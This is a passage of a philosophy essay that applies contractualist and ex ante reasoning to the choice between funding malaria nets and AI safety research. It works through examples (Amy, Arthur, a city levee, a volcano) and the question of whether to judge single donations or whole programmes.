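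Francis's view has an unwelcome implication. Suppose one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we let everyone in Texas have a migraine. If Texas has enough people, Francis would prevent the migraines and let the Californian die, because each Californian's risk is tiny. He suggests that we already accept something similar. By his rough calculation, pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems may kill between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines must do without these systems.

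The case of Ted is a strong objection to ignoring small risks altogether. Even Frick thinks his theory must give way when the numbers are large enough. Curran doesn't tell anyone to abandon AI safety research. She thinks a plausible theory should at least permit us to attend to catastrophic risks, and should also forbid letting the train run over the man, but she suspects no theory can consistently do both.

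### Malaria nets and the case of Amy

The philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author make a related argument for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. They compare work to prevent extinction with malaria nets instead of hospital treatment, and use the ex ante view. Their argument has three steps:

1. We should prevent a few grave harms rather than a much larger number of tiny ones, as when we free Jones from the electrical equipment although millions will miss part of the match.
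2. The same is true of risks. We should make a large cut in a few people's risk of death rather than a tiny cut in many people's.
3. Nets make a larger cut in some people's risk of death than work against extinction makes in anyone's.

They support the second step with an example. Amy has a 0.5 chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 0.01 chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 saves two lives in expectation (200 × 0.01), while helping Amy saves half a life. But her claim is fifty times stronger than any of theirs, so on the ex ante view we should probably help her. Fischer and his co-author don't say that we must always satisfy the strongest claim. The claims of a thousand people who each have a 0.49 chance of dying could together outweigh Amy's.

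For the third step, they cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in a million chance of an asteroid strike that causes extinction, and a common assumption that preventive work might reduce extinction risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. That reduction can't be an absolute cut in the asteroid risk, because it is a hundred times larger than the whole risk. If it means a ten-thousandth of the existing risk, then even a 10% risk from AI would fall by only 1 in 100,000. People who don't yet exist have even weaker claims, because any particular one of them has a minuscule chance of ever being born.

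Fischer and his co-author concede that AI safety work "clearly beats global poverty work even given contractualism" if the risk of extinction from AI is high enough, the work reduces that risk enough, and the danger threatens people alive now. They doubt that most people's estimates of AI risk, and of what donors can do about it, would meet these conditions.

They also allow that a terrible enough fate can make up for a low probability. Cutting one person's risk of fifty years of torture from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 might matter more than cutting another's risk of death from 20% to 10%. But they think AI may be so unlikely to cause such fates that contractualists can disregard them.

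### How large the reduction would have to be

On the ex ante view, the concession depends on how much AI work changes each person's chances. By GiveWell's figures for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a year under an effective net cuts a young child's risk of death by 0.21 to 0.49 percentage points. The AI figures below, apart from Arthur's, are illustrations of what a whole programme might achieve.

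| Act | Cut in each person's risk of death | People helped | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating Arthur's patients | Almost 1 | 10 | About 10 |
| Arthur's gift to AI research | 1 in 2 million | 100 million | 50 |
| AI work with a small effect | 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 800,000 |
| AI work with a large effect | 1 in 100 | 8 billion | 80 million |
| A year under an effective net | 1 in 470 to 1 in 200 | 1 child | 0.002 to 0.005 |

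If the AI work cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000, the child's claim to a net is 21 to 49 times stronger than anyone's claim to the AI work. Amy's claim is stronger than that of each of the 200 by a similar factor, so Fischer and his co-author would presumably choose the nets. But the expected loss is two lives among the 200 and 800,000 here, so someone who would save Amy may well hesitate to choose the nets.

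If the AI work cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it benefits each person two to five times as much as a year under a net benefits the child. The child is also one of the eight billion, so she would gain more from the AI work than from the net. The two benefits would be equal at a cut of somewhere between 0.21 and 0.49 percentage points. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a cut of that size would remove between a fiftieth and a twentieth of it. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptical forecasters thought, even eliminating it would not be enough.

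One year may be too short a period to compare. Protecting a child for her first five years would cut her risk by roughly 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, slightly more than the AI work with the large effect. This would take three or four nets, since GiveWell finds that only about half of nets in the country are still in good condition after eighteen months. It would still be very cheap, at about $6 for each additional net.

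Even with the large effect, each of Arthur's patients has a claim about a hundred times stronger than anyone's claim to the AI work. On a theory that never adds up claims, Arthur should therefore treat ten patients and forgo 80 million lives in expectation, which is extremely hard to believe. A partially aggregative theory need not imply this. Many people think a stranger may refuse to run a 1-in-100 risk of death to save someone. If they are right, a claim to the AI work passes Curran's Sacrifice Test. Passing is only necessary for a claim to be relevant, but Curran's main reason for setting such claims aside would no longer apply.

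### Dangers that only joint action can reduce

Most work on large dangers consists of many small contributions. If we judge each contribution alone, a patient's strong claim may outweigh it every time, and nobody will ever deal with the danger.

Suppose a city of a million people has a 1-in-100 chance of a flood that would drown everyone. A levee that removes the risk would cost $100 million, and each resident has $100 to give. A thousand residents will fall ill with a fatal disease, and each can be cured for $100,000. The gifts of a thousand residents can therefore cure one patient or build a thousandth of the levee. If each part of the levee removes an equal part of the risk, those gifts would cut each resident's risk by 1 in 100,000. The patient's claim is overwhelmingly stronger than each resident's, so the donors pay for the cure. After a thousand such choices, the city has saved a thousand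 patients but has not built the levee, which would have saved 10,000 lives in expectation.

If the residents instead choose a policy before anyone falls ill, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting the disease and a 1-in-100 chance of drowning, so the levee is better for each of them. The small gifts are now counted together, which makes each resident's claim to the levee a thousand times stronger. That alone isn't enough, because a 1-in-100 risk of death is still far less serious than certain death. It also matters that nobody knows who the patients will be.

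Curran considers a similar problem in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing a city's ten million people, and an engineering project would remove the danger. The same money would cure one patient, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but her argument seems to require curing Donald. She finds this very hard to accept, since governments seem to have a duty to guard against natural disasters.

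Her solution is to assess a whole programme of projects. Suppose you can either save one life or take a lottery ticket that will save 100,000 people if it wins. If the odds are long enough, you don't expect the ticket to save anyone. With one ticket in each of many such lotteries, you can reasonably expect to win at least once. If each project dealt with a separate volcano like the one in her example, about 6,000 projects would have a 95% chance of saving at least one city (1 − 0.9995^6,000 ≈ 0.95). Ex post, the claims in favour of the programme would then need little discounting.

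Curran thinks catastrophic risks don't qualify, because each intervention changes the odds so little that a programme would need an impractical number of them, about six million at Arthur's odds. The interventions would also have to protect against separate dangers, since two donations like Arthur's would remove the whole risk to his country. Likewise, if the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, even a perfect programme has only a 10% chance of saving anyone.

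It would be strange to reject a perfect programme for that reason. Curran sees that demanding near-certainty is too strict, because a disaster programme with a 70% chance of saving lives also seems worth having. She suggests that partial aggregation could allow it. But defenders of this approach would then have to explain why a 70% chance is enough and a 10% chance of saving everyone alive isn't.

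She also distinguishes doubt about whether a measure works from doubt about whether the danger will arrive. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake, so over a long enough period we can expect them to save somebody. She thinks efforts to shape the far future are unlikely to work however long we wait. AI research could be of either sort. A dependable way to shut down a system that has escaped control would be like an earthquake-resistant building, while a theory that may not apply to any future system would be more like an effort to shape the far future.

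### Whether to judge a donation or a policy

The ex ante verdict can depend on whether we compare single gifts or whole programmes, even when the facts stay the same. Suppose a $10 billion research programme cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and every dollar contributes equally. A gift of $4,100 then saves about 33 lives in expectation but cuts each person's risk by only about 1 in 240 million. Spent on nets, the same gift saves about one life. If 20 million children might receive those nets, each child's risk falls by 1 in 20 million on average. The claims to the nets are therefore about twelve times stronger when we compare single gifts, but comparing whole programmes favours the AI work, because it reduces each person's risk by more than a year under a net reduces a child's.

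Fischer and his co-author recognise that a donation for bed nets is like choosing people at random from a large region, so each person's risk may fall only a little. They answer that the donation has a high chance of making a difference. But that is the chance of helping somebody, and on the ex ante view the strength of a person's claim depends on how much the donation helps that particular person. If the donor named a single village in advance, the villagers' claims would be far stronger, although the donation would save no more lives. This is a poor reason to prefer one village, which suggests that the number of people who might benefit shouldn't decide between nets and AI research either.

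A donor choosing between bed nets and AI safety research should compare either single gifts or whole programmes. GiveWell's grant should pay for about 46 million nets that families would not otherwise get, and avert about one death for every 690 nets. A person who pays for one net will therefore almost certainly save nobody. If so small a chance of saving someone rules out a gift to AI research, it also rules out buying a net. Nets are still worth buying because together they will save a great many children. A donor to AI research can also point to the combined effect of many gifts, though even a large programme may turn out to have saved nobody.

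Curran herself points out that judging by programmes allows a useless project to be justified as part of a good programme, because the programme as a whole is still justified with the project included. If we respond by asking what each project adds, we are back to judging each contribution alone. A better test is to imagine removing all contributions of the same kind. The city would lose its levee if every resident withheld the $100, but it would lose nothing if it cancelled every useless study of the river.

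Governments and large funders can usually choose policies, so they have little excuse for assessing each grant as if it were the only one. Francis reports Michael Otsuka's suggestion that a government might justify protecting New York, even without adding up claims, because a general policy of saving the greater expected number would be in each person's interest. The same reasoning favoured the levee. It is less convincing to someone who is already dying when the government adopts the policy, since he has little to gain from it. A government could reply that it set its health budget before he fell ill, under rules that gave him the same protection as everyone else.

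An individual donor can't choose what others do. If nobody else will pay for the levee, $100 worth of earth won't hold back the river, and she should give the money to a patient. If enough others are giving, her gift helps carry out a policy they all have reason to want, and she doesn't need to show that her gift alone will save somebody. AI safety research already has other funders, so she can treat her gift as part of a larger effort. But she still needs evidence that the effort reduces the danger and could use her money better than a hospital or a bed net programme.
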